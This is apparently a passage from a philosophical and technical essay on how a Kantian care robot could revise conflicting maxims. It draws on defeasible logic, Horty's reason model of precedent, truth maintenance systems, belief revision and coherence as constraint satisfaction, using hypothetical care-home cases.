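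Neither method fully replaces deletion. In law, annulling a norm cancels its effects from the beginning, while abrogating it usually leaves its past effects standing. In *Changing Legal Systems* (2008), Governatori and Rotolo tried to reproduce both operations in Defeasible Logic with methods from belief revision, and concluded that these methods could only partly do so.

The first approach was to contract the set of conclusions in a way that satisfies all the AGM postulates. Suppose the law taxes high incomes at the top rate, and Nino has a high income. If the program contracts by "Nino has a high income", it ends up with the rule that the top rate is due whatever the income, so correcting the evidence about one taxpayer changes the tax law.

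Their next method adds a *defeater*, a rule that can block a conclusion but can't support the opposite one. The defeater targets the conclusion of the unwanted rule, and it has to be weaker than any other rule with that conclusion, or it would block those rules too. This produces the effects of annulment, but the annulled norm is still in the system. Governatori and Rotolo think the method suits *derogation*, by which they mean the introduction of an exception. (Alchourrón and Makinson used the same word for removing a norm.)

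Deleting the rule works for annulment but not for abrogation. Suppose the care robot has another maxim: "When a relative is entitled to see an entry about treatment, I will phone that relative if the treatment changes." Ruth's daughter became entitled to see such an entry under Show in May, and the home drops Show in June. If the robot then works out its duties from the remaining maxims, it can't derive that she was ever entitled to see the entry, so the calls stop. That is the right result for an annulment, but after an abrogation she might reasonably expect the calls to continue.

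Governatori and Rotolo can restore chosen consequences by adding rules, but they find it hard, if not impossible, to represent changes that take effect in the past. They propose labelling each rule with the time it enters the system and the time it takes effect. For the robot, an exception is suitable if the home still wants Show but finds it too broad. If the home decides that Show was wrong from the start, the robot needs to delete it and probably needs these time labels as well.

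Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, revised only the priorities among rules and left the facts and rules unchanged. Their motivating case is a citizen in court, who can't rewrite the law but can argue about which of two laws prevails. In their example, Charlie, an immigrant with an Italian parent, applies to join the Italian army under a 1992 statute. The army rejects him under an article of the constitution, which ranks above statutes. Neither side disputes the facts or the wording of either norm, but his lawyer argues that the statute should prevail because it deals specifically with foreigners who enlist to gain citizenship.

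A care home could divide authority in a similar way, with a programmer fixing the maxims and a manager adjusting the priorities. The manager could not make the robot withhold an entry by changing the ranking if none of its maxims supports withholding it. Finding a suitable ranking can also be hard. Governatori and colleagues prove that revising a theory through its priorities alone is in general NP-complete, and their three revision operators satisfy only some of the AGM postulates. But once someone has chosen the priorities, the program can compute the consequences in time proportional to the size of the theory.

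### Horty's reason model

A ranking of whole maxims is often too coarse. Suppose Ruth's pills are for hay fever, so nobody is in danger, and the manager ranks Confide above Show. Then Albert, another resident, tells the robot in confidence that he has had chest pains all day, and his son asks for the log. Under this ranking, the robot doesn't tell the son about the chest pains. The manager could add an exception for danger, and others as more cases come up.

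Judges in common-law countries develop the law in roughly this way, through decisions that bind later courts. In *The Logic of Precedent*, the philosopher John Horty (2025) gives a detailed logical account of how a past decision can bind, which he calls the *reason model* and derives from a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. Under this model, later courts must respect how an earlier court ranked the reasons in its case, but they need not follow the rule it announced.

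The model starts from *factors*, features of a situation that each favour one side. In the care home, each factor favours either showing an entry or withholding it. A *reason* is a set of factors favouring the same side. A decided case consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the reason the decision-maker gave for that outcome.

Let X be the set of factors present in a case and U the reason for the decision. The decision ranks a set V of factors for the winning side above a set W of factors for the losing side whenever:

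W ⊆ X and U ⊆ V

So the stated reason outweighs everything that was present on the other side, and it still does when other factors on its own side are added to it. The rankings from all the decided cases form one combined ranking, which is inconsistent if it puts some V above some W and also W above V. In a new case, the decision-maker may choose either side, for any reason present, as long as the combined ranking stays consistent.

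Suppose the manager has decided the cases of Ruth and Albert, and the robot now has to decide Mei's:

| Resident | Factors for showing | Factors for withholding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | request, health | confidence | Withhold, because of confidence |
| Albert | request, health, danger | confidence | Show, because of danger |
| Mei | request, health | confidence, mention of another resident | To be decided |

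The decision about Ruth ranks confidence above the family's request, the relevance to her health, and the two combined. It doesn't settle how confidence compares with danger, so the manager is free to have Albert's entry shown, but the reason has to include danger. If the manager's only reason were that Albert's son had asked, that would rank a request above confidence and contradict the decision about Ruth.

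In Mei's case, the robot must withhold the entry. Any reason for showing it would have to come from the request and the entry's relevance to health, both of which the manager has already ranked below confidence.

In Albert's case, the manager did what lawyers call *distinguishing* a precedent, which means pointing to a relevant difference between the new case and the old one. *Overruling* would reverse the ranking, for example by deciding that a family's request outweighs confidence. Horty counts his model's sharp separation of the two as an advantage. Any court may distinguish an earlier decision, but only some courts have the authority to overrule it. A home could similarly let the robot distinguish the manager's decisions but not overrule them.

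A precedent settles more later cases when the decision-maker states the reason for it more broadly. If the reason lists every factor on the winning side, the precedent binds only later cases that are at least as strong for that side. Horty shows that this *a fortiori* view of precedent is a special case of his own view.

The model also works when precedents already conflict, because Horty requires only that a new decision add no new inconsistency. The robot could therefore keep making decisions after two managers had contradicted each other.

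### Narrowed rules and the order of cases

Lawyers usually describe precedent in terms of rules. In those terms, Ruth's case establishes the rule "withhold whatever a resident says in confidence", and Albert's case narrows it by adding "unless it reveals a danger". But a rule that later judges can rewrite doesn't seem to bind them. The legal theorists Joseph Raz and A. W. B. Simpson replied that judges may rewrite a rule only by adding restrictions, and that the narrowed rule must still give the original outcome in every case that relied on it.

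The manager therefore can't replace Ruth's rule with "withhold whatever mentions pills", because that rule also covers remarks that nobody made in confidence. "Withhold confided remarks unless the family asks" is narrower than the original rule, but it would reverse the outcome in Ruth's case.

In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty proved that two models of precedent are equivalent. One narrows rules under Raz and Simpson's conditions, and the other keeps a ranking of reasons consistent. A sketch with two cases suggests why, though it is not Horty's proof. By the definition above, two opposite decisions contradict each other exactly when the reason for each was also present in the other case. Adding an exception to the earlier rule for the later reason would then reverse the earlier decision, because that reason was present in the earlier case. If the later reason was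 absent from the earlier case, the exception leaves that decision unchanged. A programmer could therefore store either maxims with their exceptions or a ranking of reasons, whichever is easier to inspect.

With either form of storage, the order of cases matters because it affects which decisions people are free to make. It does not affect the combined ranking that a given set of decisions produces, provided the reasons for them stay the same. If the day manager would put confidence above a family's request and the night manager would do the opposite, whoever first meets a case like Ruth's settles the matter for both. Horty's courts may add to the ranking they inherit but may not revise it, so earlier decisions constrain later ones. Henderson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Describing the Development of Case Law*, observe that much other computational work on legal cases does not refer to their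 order.

The night manager does lose less than a maxim that arrives late under the one-by-one procedure, which would reject that maxim entirely. The night manager can still rank danger, or any other factor absent from Ruth's case, above confidence.

Horty defends precedent as one sensible way to combine different people's values into a ranking they can share. He does not claim that it leads to a uniquely correct ranking. This is a good defence for managers who have to run a home together, but it doesn't answer the objection from contingency, since two homes with the same residents could still arrive at opposite rankings.

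### Precedent in machine ethics

In 2022 Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed that machines could acquire moral knowledge in the same way. In *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) describes the approach as a hybrid. People supply the norms by deciding particular cases, as in bottom-up methods, but the machine stores them in an explicit logical form, as in top-down ones. Nobody has to write a complete moral theory in advance, and several people can contribute. When systems learn norms only from data, it is unclear what norms they have learned, and Canavotto and Horty's approach is meant to avoid this problem.

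Canavotto gives a robot childminder as an example of a possible application. Horty's household example, which he uses to introduce precedent, suggests how such a robot might learn. Emma, who is nine, asks to stay up and watch television. She has done her chores and homework but hasn't finished her dinner. Her mother, Jo, says yes because Emma is nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks too. He has done his chores but hasn't finished his dinner or done his homework. His father, Jack, says no because of the homework. Jack could not have cited the dinner, because Jo had already ranked being at least nine above an unfinished dinner.

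Suppose a robot stores both decisions and looks after the children on the third evening. If Emma has again left only her dinner unfinished, the robot has to let her stay up. If she has also skipped her homework, it has to refuse. If she has skipped her homework but it is her birthday, either answer is consistent with the precedents, provided the robot treats birthdays as a reason to let her stay up. The robot can detect that her parents haven't settled this case and ask them. That seems an advantage over a machine that has to produce a verdict from whatever maxims it has.

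The quality of the robot's precedents depends on the judgment of the people who set them. A ranking that puts a quiet ward first could be as consistent as the two sedation maxims, so a Kantian machine would still have to test whether the maxims behind those people's decisions can be universalized.

It is also debatable whether a machine should treat its own past decisions as binding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, institutions often treat an earlier decision as relevant to a new one, whereas an individual who notices an inconsistency may conclude that the earlier decision was a mistake. A robot that deals with many families on behalf of a home resembles an institution, and the families have a claim to similar treatment. A robot that formed a maxim by itself last week, and whose maxim no one has yet relied on, is more like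 the individual.

Gabriel Broughton makes a related criticism of the standard model of precedent, which treats a court as equally free to modify a higher court's precedents and its own. He argues that any model must distinguish the two to capture the American doctrine. The care robot could likewise have more freedom to narrow its own maxims than to narrow the manager's.

Later work added structure to the model. The robot can't observe confidence directly and has to infer it from more basic facts, such as Ruth lowering her voice or asking it not to tell. This makes confidence an *intermediate factor*. Trevor Bench-Capon argues that such factors play no part in how precedents constrain later decisions. Canavotto and Horty disagree in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, which builds on their earlier extension of the reason model to hierarchies of factors.

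According to the Vienna research fund WWTF, the AXAIS project, led by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis, aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain. It also aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions. The main results so far on precedent-based machine ethics are formal and don't show how well people would supply the factors and decisions in practice.

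Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2020) take another approach in *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY*. They treat a legal rule as a preference between values that holds only in stated circumstances, without numerical weights. In their example, health security outweighs freedom of movement if there is a pandemic and a voluntary shutdown has failed. They tested the theory by reconstructing property disputes over wild animals in Isabelle, the proof assistant that Singh used for the universalization test. A programmer might therefore be able to combine conditional preferences with that test, although nobody appears to have tried.

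### Exceptions made to fit

If a machine may add any exception, it can accept every candidate maxim. It only has to add "unless an accepted maxim requires otherwise" to the candidate's circumstances, and the candidate will never conflict with the accepted maxims. Unlimited narrowing would therefore make the coherence test vacuous, as Powers worried a consistency test on single maxims might be.

The machine could also narrow its accepted maxims to let in a bad candidate. Karli's false promise conflicts with the maxim "when I have promised to repay a loan, I will repay it." The conflict disappears if the machine restricts that maxim to loans it intended to repay when it promised. Running the universalization test first keeps the false promise out. The machine should also test the narrowed versions of older maxims, since a maxim that passes with one set of circumstances may fail with another.

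But John Doe's maxim of lying when one's name is John Doe passes the universalization test as well, so something has to limit what a maxim's circumstances may include. Olson leaves circumstances out altogether, which also rules out sensible exceptions such as the one for confided remarks. Singh requires that the circumstances imply neither the act nor the goal, but this doesn't rule out John Doe's maxim, because his name implies neither. A ban on proper names would rule it out, but he could get round the ban by describing himself as someone born in a certain town on a certain day with a scar on his left hand.

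Kantians usually reply that a maxim has to be the principle on which the agent really acts. John Doe would tell the same lie if he had a different name, so his name is not part of his maxim. This reply works well for people, who can misdescribe their own motives, but less well for a program, which acts on the maxims it stores. If a robot's version of Confide contains the clause "unless the resident's name is Ruth", the robot will reveal Ruth's secrets but would keep them if she had another name, so the clause accurately describes how it behaves.

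A different limit comes from Barbara Herman, who argued in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985) that people approach the categorical imperative with *rules of moral salience*, learned mostly in growing up, about which features of a situation need moral attention. Horty's factors could play this role for a machine. A fact can distinguish a new case from a precedent only if it is on the list of factors and favours the right side, and being named Ruth favours neither side.

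This limit works as long as the list is fixed, but a fixed list also excludes good exceptions that nobody anticipated. If the manager had left danger off the list, the robot would have had to keep Albert's chest pains from his son. But if the robot may add a factor whenever it meets a conflict, it can tailor its maxims again.

Raz and Simpson's conditions don't prevent tailoring either. "Withhold confided remarks, except on Tuesdays" is narrower than the original rule, and it preserves the outcome in Ruth's case if her daughter asked on a Friday. The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin argue that such constraints are illusory, because a judge can reformulate any rule that violates them as an equivalent rule that satisfies them.

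The universalization test can at least reject some exceptions, because a maxim includes its purpose. The purpose of Confide is to keep the resident's trust. Suppose every carer followed it with the exception "unless the family asks for the log." Residents would find out that anything they confided could reach their families on request, and they would stop confiding. The narrowed maxim would no longer achieve its purpose if everyone followed it. The purpose of Show is to keep families informed, and if every carer left out confided remarks, families would still learn about nearly everything else. So the test favours narrowing Show over narrowing Confide in this way, which is more than consistency or the usual legal criteria could do. (This is a derivation, and it depends on background facts about what residents and families would come to expect.)

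The test is much less useful against small exceptions. If carers kept every secret except on the first Tuesday in March, residents would probably go on confiding, so the maxim would pass. A hundred such exceptions could destroy residents' trust, although each is harmless by itself. The machine therefore has to universalize them together, as with Karli's two maxims about sick neighbours, though even that won't catch a single small exception aimed at one person.

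*Rightful Machines* (Wright, 2018) gives a Kantian argument that conflicting duties must sometimes be narrowed. It holds that justice demands a consistent system of legal duties and rights, so we must revise strict legal duties when they conflict. But the demand for consistency does not determine how to revise them. In an example Wright borrows from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, rules of debate make people's rights to speak compatible by limiting them, and the limits are set to produce a good debate, not to give everyone as much freedom as possible.

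Wright follows Kant in holding that no individual has the authority to settle such conflicts for everyone. Public institutions have to settle them, through laws to which everyone could consent. In the care home, then, the robot shouldn't invent exceptions privately. The home should announce them, and residents and families should all be able to accept them. An exception for confided remarks that reveal a danger might well qualify, but it is hard to see how Ruth could consent to one for residents named Ruth.

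Limits on the wording of a maxim therefore probably won't stop a machine from writing exceptions just to escape conflicts, because it can always find a description that satisfies the limits and fits the case that caused the conflict. A better check is to ask whether the exception would be justified if there were no conflict to remove. Danger to Albert is a reason to tell his son whether or not the robot has accepted Show, whereas the fact that it is Tuesday is not a reason to tell anyone. The check requires a judgement about reasons that none of these logics supplies, and the home can repeat it later only if the robot has stored the reason with each exception.

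## Recording why each maxim was accepted or refused

A robot needs to store its reasons for accepting or refusing whole maxims, as well as its reasons for exceptions. If it stores only verdicts, it can't tell which ones to reconsider when a background fact changes.

Suppose the care robot keeps a separate set of maxims for each resident. For Ruth, it accepted Show because her daughter, who is her only family, holds legal authority over her care. It then refused Confide because Confide clashes with Log and Show. Its memory now has Log and Show marked "accepted" and Confide marked "refused". In June the daughter's authority lapses.

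Show passes the coherence test again in June, as it did in May, because the lapse removes the reason for Show without adding a reason against it. (The result would be different if the background facts included a law against showing records to anyone without authority.) Confide still contradicts Log and Show, so it fails again. The robot therefore keeps showing the log to someone who no longer has authority to see it.

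To detect the problem, the robot needs a *justification record*, a stored list of the facts and maxims that each acceptance or refusal depended on.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

In 1979 Jon Doyle published a design for keeping such records, the *truth maintenance system*. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle 1978) gives an earlier, shorter account. A separate program does the reasoning and, whenever it draws a conclusion, sends the system a list of what the conclusion depends on.

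Each belief or rule has a *node*. A *justification* supports one node and contains two lists of other nodes, an *in-list* and an *out-list*. A node is *in* if it has at least one valid justification and *out* otherwise. A justification is valid when every node on its in-list is in and every node on its out-list is out. The out-list makes the system non-monotonic, because a justification stops being valid if a node on that list changes from out to in.

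A maxim is "out" when the robot has no valid justification for following it, which doesn't mean the maxim is false. If Confide is out, the robot still hasn't adopted a maxim of betraying confidences.

To label the nodes, the system first marks the *premises* as "in", since their justifications have two empty lists and are therefore always valid. It then looks for other justifications that are now valid, marks the nodes they support as "in", and repeats this step. When the reasoning program adds or removes a justification, the system follows the links from the affected node and relabels whatever depends on it.

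Every node that is in must be supported by a non-circular chain of valid justifications. The system would therefore leave out the two sedation maxims, which support only each other.

Ruth's case needs six nodes. *Pass* is the fact that Confide passed the universalization test, and *Clash* is the conclusion that Log and Show together rule Confide out. The table omits the universalization tests for Log and Show.

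| Node | In-list | Out-list | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | empty | empty | in | out |
| Log | empty | empty | in | in |
| Pass | empty | empty | in | in |
| Show | Authority | empty | in | out |
| Clash | Log, Show | empty | in | out |
| Confide | Pass | Clash | out | in |

When the authority lapses, the home removes the justification for Authority, and that node goes out. Show's only justification has Authority on its in-list, so Show goes out too. Clash needs both Log and Show, so it also goes out. Clash was the only obstacle to Confide, which has already passed the universalization test, so Confide comes in.

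The last step depends on the record of the refusal. A robot that kept records only for the maxims it accepted would withdraw Show but have no reason to look at Confide again, and Ruth would have no assurance that it would keep her next secret.

The record should also contain every reason for a maxim, including any that the robot finds after accepting it. If the home had promised Ruth's daughter access to the log, Show would have a second justification. The robot would then keep Show after the lapse and continue to refuse Confide.

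### When the authority returns

If the daughter regains her authority in September, the justifications in the table require the robot to accept Show again and drop Confide again, even if Ruth has confided in it all summer. Show can block Confide, but not the reverse, only because the robot accepted Show first.

A programmer could instead let each maxim block the other. In both May and September, there are then two acceptable labellings, one in which Show is accepted and one in which Confide is. Doyle's system tries to change the current labelling as little as possible, though it only approximates this because an exact search would be slow. In September it therefore keeps Confide and leaves Show out. The robot now has the same facts and candidate maxims as in May but a different accepted set. (Both results are derived from Doyle's rules.) So a justification record doesn't remove order dependence,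 but it does let an inspector see which maxims block which.

### Tracing a contradiction

The reasoning program can record the Clash node only if it finds the clash before accepting Confide. If it had compared maxims only in pairs, it would have accepted all three, and the contradiction would have appeared when Ruth's daughter asked for the log.

The reasoning program has to mark a node such as "the robot must both show this entry and withhold it" as a contradiction, because the truth maintenance system has no information about what the nodes mean. Doyle complains that many descriptions wrongly credit the system with keeping beliefs consistent, when it only keeps the nodes in agreement with their justifications.

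When a contradiction node comes in, *dependency-directed backtracking* traces its justifications back to the *assumptions* behind it. An assumption is a node whose current justification has something on its out-list, so the system holds it only while there is no contrary information. The procedure records that these assumptions can't all hold, then defeats one of them by justifying a node on its out-list.

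Suppose Log is a premise and the robot follows Confide unless Confide has been suspended. The robot also assumes the daughter has authority unless it is told that her authority has lapsed. The trace then leads to two assumptions, Confide and Authority. If the procedure defeats Confide, it records the conflict and Authority as the justification for "Confide is suspended." This justification is a usable record of the refusal, and the suspension ends automatically if the daughter's authority lapses.

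But the procedure might defeat Authority instead. It would then supply a justification for "the authority has lapsed", and the robot would hold a false belief about the law because its maxims conflict. Making Show an assumption too would not prevent this, because the procedure skips assumptions that depend on other assumptions, and Show depends on Authority.

A programmer who uses backtracking on maxims should therefore enter the facts as premises, which the procedure never removes. (This is an inference, since Doyle doesn't discuss maxims.) The maxims can't all be premises, however, because the procedure leaves a contradiction in place if no assumption lies behind it.

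### Keeping several sets side by side

Doyle's system has only one labelling at a time. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, objects that this makes it very hard to compare two equally plausible solutions. His programs for finding faults in electronic circuits needed to consider several incompatible explanations of the same measurements. He also points out that the search for a labelling can be slow, and that some loops of justifications with out-lists can make the search run forever. For example, if Log blocks Confide, Confide blocks Show and Show blocks Log, no labelling satisfies all three justifications.

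In de Kleer's system, each node has a *label* that lists the smallest consistent sets of assumptions from which the node follows. A set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction is a *nogood*, and the system excludes it and every larger set that contains it. To find out whether a node holds under a given set of assumptions, the program only has to check whether that set includes one of the sets in the node's label.

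We can set up Ruth's case with four assumptions. A is the daughter's legal authority, and L, S and C are the robot's decisions to adopt Log, Show and Confide. Adopting Show has an effect only if the daughter has authority, so the label of "the robot shows her the log" contains the set {A, S}. Together, the four assumptions produce the clash, so {A, L, S, C} is a nogood. The other fifteen subsets are consistent, and the largest are {A, L, S}, {A, L, C}, {A, S, C} and {L, S, C}.

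The first three correspond to the three accepted sets that different orders of arrival can produce. The fourth describes June, when the robot can keep all three decisions because S has no effect without A. The system has already worked out what follows from each set, so when the authority lapses the robot only has to switch sets.

De Kleer notes that the labels don't depend on the order in which the assumptions, nodes and justifications arrive. The order therefore doesn't affect what the machine stores. But in May the robot still has to act on one of the first three sets, and the labels don't determine which.

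With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible sets, yet de Kleer considers his system practical even for a thousand assumptions. Contradictions usually involve only a few assumptions, and each one rules out a large part of the search. For instance, the system can represent twenty separate conflicting pairs of maxims with twenty nogoods, without listing every accepted set they allow.

De Kleer says that conventional systems suit tasks that need one solution, while his suits tasks that need all of them. A robot on duty needs only one accepted set of maxims, so Doyle's conventional system is probably adequate for it. De Kleer's would be more useful to a manager who wants to compare policies before choosing one.

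To withdraw a justification by de Kleer's method, the programmer attaches an extra assumption to it in advance and later declares that assumption contradictory. Undoing the declaration can mean recomputing the label of every node. If the daughter's authority may return in September, it is therefore better to stop using the sets that contain A than to declare A contradictory. Declaring A contradictory is reasonable if the document that gave her authority turns out to be a forgery.

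### Mistaken facts and changed facts

A lapse and a forgery both lead the robot to stop believing that the daughter has authority, but only the forgery shows that its earlier belief was false. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon made this distinction in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). Rott explains in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief* (1999) that a reasoner *revises* its beliefs when it receives new information about an unchanged world, and *updates* them when the world has changed. AGM is a theory of revision.

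The two operations can give different results even when the new information contradicts nothing the robot believes. Suppose exactly one of Mei's two children, a son and a daughter, has legal authority over her care, and the robot doesn't know which. It then receives the message "the son has no authority."

If the message comes from someone who has just checked the register, the robot should revise. It keeps its belief that either the son or the daughter has authority, and concludes that the daughter does. If the message means that the son gave up this morning any authority he had, the robot should update. The daughter may have had authority all along, or the son may have had it until this morning and now nobody does. The robot can't tell which, so it has no justification for showing the daughter the log.

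Rott gives the rule behind this result. If K and K′ are two sets of beliefs and * is an update by a fixed statement, then (K ∩ K′)* = K* ∩ K′*. The robot can update each possibility separately and keep whatever the results have in common. AGM revision doesn't generally satisfy this rule.

For a maxim accepted under the old facts, the difference matters mostly for judging what the robot has already done. If the authority lapsed in June, the robot was right to accept Show and to show the daughter the log in May. If the document was a forgery, Show never had the justification that the robot recorded, and Ruth may be owed an apology. In that case, refusing Confide was also a mistake from the beginning. Legal logicians distinguish abrogating a norm from annulling it in much the same way.

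Doyle's labels are the same in both cases, since Authority, Show and Clash become "out" and Confide becomes "in". A justification record for maxims therefore needs to include both the date each fact became true or false and the date the robot learned of it.

Updates cause more trouble for maxims that the robot refused on moral grounds. If families came to believe reassuring reports however often carers lied, an update would remove the robot's ground for refusing to lie to them. The refusal would stand if the robot instead stored facts about what rational people should believe, which is Millgram's alternative, because those facts don't change with people's habits.

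### Keeping beliefs without their reasons

A truth maintenance system drops a belief when the belief loses its last justification. Coherence theorists think this is often a mistake. They hold that a belief only needs to fit with the reasoner's other beliefs, however the reasoner acquired it. Gilbert Harman defended this position in *Change in View* (1986), as did Gärdenfors in a 1990 paper on foundations and coherence theories. Doyle answered both in 1992.

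One of their arguments relies on experiments in which people seldom remembered why they came to believe something, and often went on believing it after the original evidence had been completely discredited. Harman and Gärdenfors concluded that people don't keep track of their justifications. Doyle accepts the findings but denies that a useful program has to copy human habits. His reply seems right for the care robot. A staff member who had forgotten why Ruth's daughter could see the log might well keep showing it to her after June, and the home has no reason to want a robot that makes the same mistake.

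Harman also held that people may go on accepting what they already accept unless they have a special reason to stop. Doyle replies that a truth maintenance system can include this principle by giving each belief one more justification, with an empty in-list and with "someone has directly challenged this belief" on its out-list. The belief then stays in until someone challenges it directly.

If Show had this kind of justification, it would remain accepted after the daughter's authority lapsed, until someone objected. That may be sensible for a belief, since a belief that has caused no trouble is often true. It is much less convincing for a maxim that affects other people, since Ruth may have raised no objection only because she doesn't know who has been reading the log.

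Gärdenfors also argued that keeping track of justifications takes a lot of work and brings far too little benefit, since people seldom have to withdraw one. Doyle objects that Gärdenfors doesn't analyze how much work it takes. When all the out-lists are empty, updating the labels takes time at worst proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs that the justifications mention. With nonempty out-lists it can take exponential time, but so can revision by a fixed entrenchment ranking. Doyle admits that he has no precise figure for how much computation it takes to change the ranking itself.

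The argument that withdrawals are rare is also weaker in a care home than in ordinary life. Legal authorizations lapse, residents move out and doctors change prescriptions, so many of the facts behind the robot's maxims will change within a year.

Gärdenfors's last argument is that a reasoner with an entrenchment ranking doesn't need separate records, because the ranking already contains information about reasons. In his example, someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If the person gives up the belief that it is raining, the ranking determines whether they also give up the belief that Oscar is wearing his hat. Wolfgang Spohn had similarly proposed defining one belief as a reason for another if giving up the first always means giving up the second.

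Doyle points out that this definition works only when a belief has a single reason. If Show depended on both the daughter's authority and a promise from the home, the robot could give up either one and keep Show, so by Spohn's definition neither would be a reason for it. Gärdenfors himself noticed that the definition allows reasons to be circular, and he hoped for a better one.

Doyle replies more broadly that the two approaches differ less than their defenders suppose. Both are designed to change as little as possible, and neither permanently fixes which beliefs are basic. Backtracking also resembles revision by entrenchment, because it ranks the assumptions and defeats a low-ranking one. He thinks reason maintenance is the most practical way to build a coherence system, though he leaves open whether either approach can fully reproduce the other.

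Doyle's argument about convenience is also relevant to maxims. When a program draws a new inference, adding one justification is easier than reordering a complete ranking. The usual criteria for such rankings can also conflict. Doyle and Michael Wellman showed that combining them is a form of social choice, the problem of turning many voters' preferences into one ranking. Kenneth Arrow's theorem implies that no method of doing this satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

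### Explaining a duty to Ruth

In May, Ruth asks why the robot will let her daughter read what she said in confidence. If the robot has kept justification records, it can trace the decision back through its reasons. It refused Confide because of Log and Show, and it accepted Show because her daughter has legal authority over her care. Ruth can dispute any of these steps. She might reply that the authority covers her money but not her health. If she is right, Show loses its justification and the robot has to reconsider Confide.

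A robot that follows the coherence approach can explain less. Doyle notes that in a logically closed set every belief follows from the others, so the set by itself doesn't distinguish a reason from a consequence. The robot could add that Show is more entrenched than Confide, but this would explain only which maxim it gave up, and Ruth wants to know why her daughter's access outranks her privacy.

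Harman's version of coherence includes explanatory relations as well as consistency, so such a robot could also describe how Show fits with its other maxims. Doyle replies that we can know how beliefs are related in these ways without knowing why anyone holds them. The difference matters for duties because a maxim can fit well with a robot's other maxims and still give Ruth no reason to accept what the robot does to her, as the sedation maxims show.

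Justification records have a limit too, because every explanation stops at a premise. Log is a premise in the table, so the robot has no answer if Ruth asks why it wrote her remark down at all. A Kantian machine should trace each explanation back at least to the universalization test and store the background facts that the test used. Otherwise it can explain which maxim blocked which, but not why it was permissible to act on either.

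The robot's explanation may also not match its behaviour. Doyle observes that a program can record reasons without using them to revise its beliefs. A robot might keep or drop maxims by their rank and look up the stored reasons only when somebody asks. In July it could then tell Ruth that it shows her daughter the log because of an authority that lapsed in June. The home can prevent this by making the robot use the same records to explain its maxims and to decide whether to keep them.

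## Computational models of reflective equilibrium

When maxims conflict, a one-by-one coherence test favours the older ones, AGM revision favours the newest, and *reflective equilibrium* favours neither. A reasoner using this method starts with moral judgements and looks for principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she may change either, and she keeps adjusting them until they support each other. She might give up a principle because it implies that the robot should read Ruth's secret to her daughter, or give up a judgement about Ruth because no acceptable principle fits it.

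In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) credit Nelson Goodman with the method, which he used to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls with naming it and introducing it into ethics. Norman Daniels later argued for a *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which principles and judgements must also fit relevant background theories, including empirical ones.

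According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people make judgements at every level of generality, from verdicts on single cases to first principles. A judgement expresses what someone actually thinks, while a principle is a candidate for representing that outlook. A care robot's judgements could therefore include maxims such as Confide as well as verdicts on cases like Ruth's. Its principles would be a smaller set of statements that explains those judgements.

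A machine that accumulates maxims settles one question at a time. In reflective equilibrium, the machine can later reject a maxim it has accepted, or the judgement that led to it, because it fits badly with everything else. A program for this method has to score whole sets of principles and judgements and search for the best set.

### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) defines coherence as an optimization problem. The *elements* are whatever the reasoner has to accept or reject. Two elements that fit together have a *positive constraint* between them, which the reasoner satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. Two elements that conflict have a *negative constraint*, which she satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent way to divide the elements into accepted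 and rejected maximizes the total weight of the satisfied constraints. In ethics, the elements are principles and judgements, the positive constraints come from one element justifying another, and the negative constraints come from inconsistency.

Suppose the care home is working out who may see health records. It has two rival principles and two judgements:

- Choice: residents decide who sees their records.
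- Family: families may always see their relatives' records.
- Neighbour: the robot should refuse to show Ruth's record to a neighbour, because she objects.
- Mei: the robot should show Mei's record to her daughter, because Mei has asked it to.

Choice and Family contradict each other whenever a resident wants to keep her record from her family. Choice supports both judgements, while Family supports only the one about Mei, since it doesn't mention neighbours. Thagard and Verbeurgt give an example with the same pattern of constraints, in which two hypotheses compete and one explains more than the other.

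Let the conflict between the principles have weight 3, each link from Choice weight 2, and the link between Family and Mei weight 1. There are sixteen ways to divide the four elements into accepted and rejected. The table shows the scores for the eight that accept the judgement about Mei, both with these weights and with every weight set to 1.

| Accepted | W with these weights (of 8) | W with equal weights (of 4) |
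|---|---|---|
| Choice, Family, Neighbour, Mei | 5 | 3 |
| Choice, Family, Mei | 3 | 2 |
| Choice, Neighbour, Mei | 7 | 3 |
| Choice, Mei | 5 | 2 |
| Family, Neighbour, Mei | 4 | 2 |
| Family, Mei | 6 | 3 |
| Neighbour, Mei | 0 | 0 |
| Mei | 2 | 1 |

The best of these accepts Choice and both judgements and violates only the link between Family and Mei. With equal weights, three rows tie for first, and one of them accepts both principles even though they contradict each other. Maximizing W allows this because other constraints can outweigh a contradiction, so a robot that has to act on its principles needs a stricter rule.

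The other eight divisions reject the judgement about Mei, and each is the exact reverse of one in the table. Reversing a division never changes its score, because a constraint depends only on whether two elements are on the same side. So accepting Family and rejecting everything else also scores 7. The same symmetry affects Door, the maxim of staying outside closed doors, and the nine maxims that conflict with it. Accepting Door alone satisfies all nine conflicts, and so does accepting the other nine. (These results follow from the definition of W.)

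Thagard and Verbeurgt call a problem *pure* if it favours no particular elements. They say all the coherence theories with working programs are *discriminating*, meaning they give some elements priority without guaranteeing their acceptance. For the care home, a programmer could add half a point for each judgement the robot accepts. Choice with both judgements then scores 8, and Family alone still scores 7.

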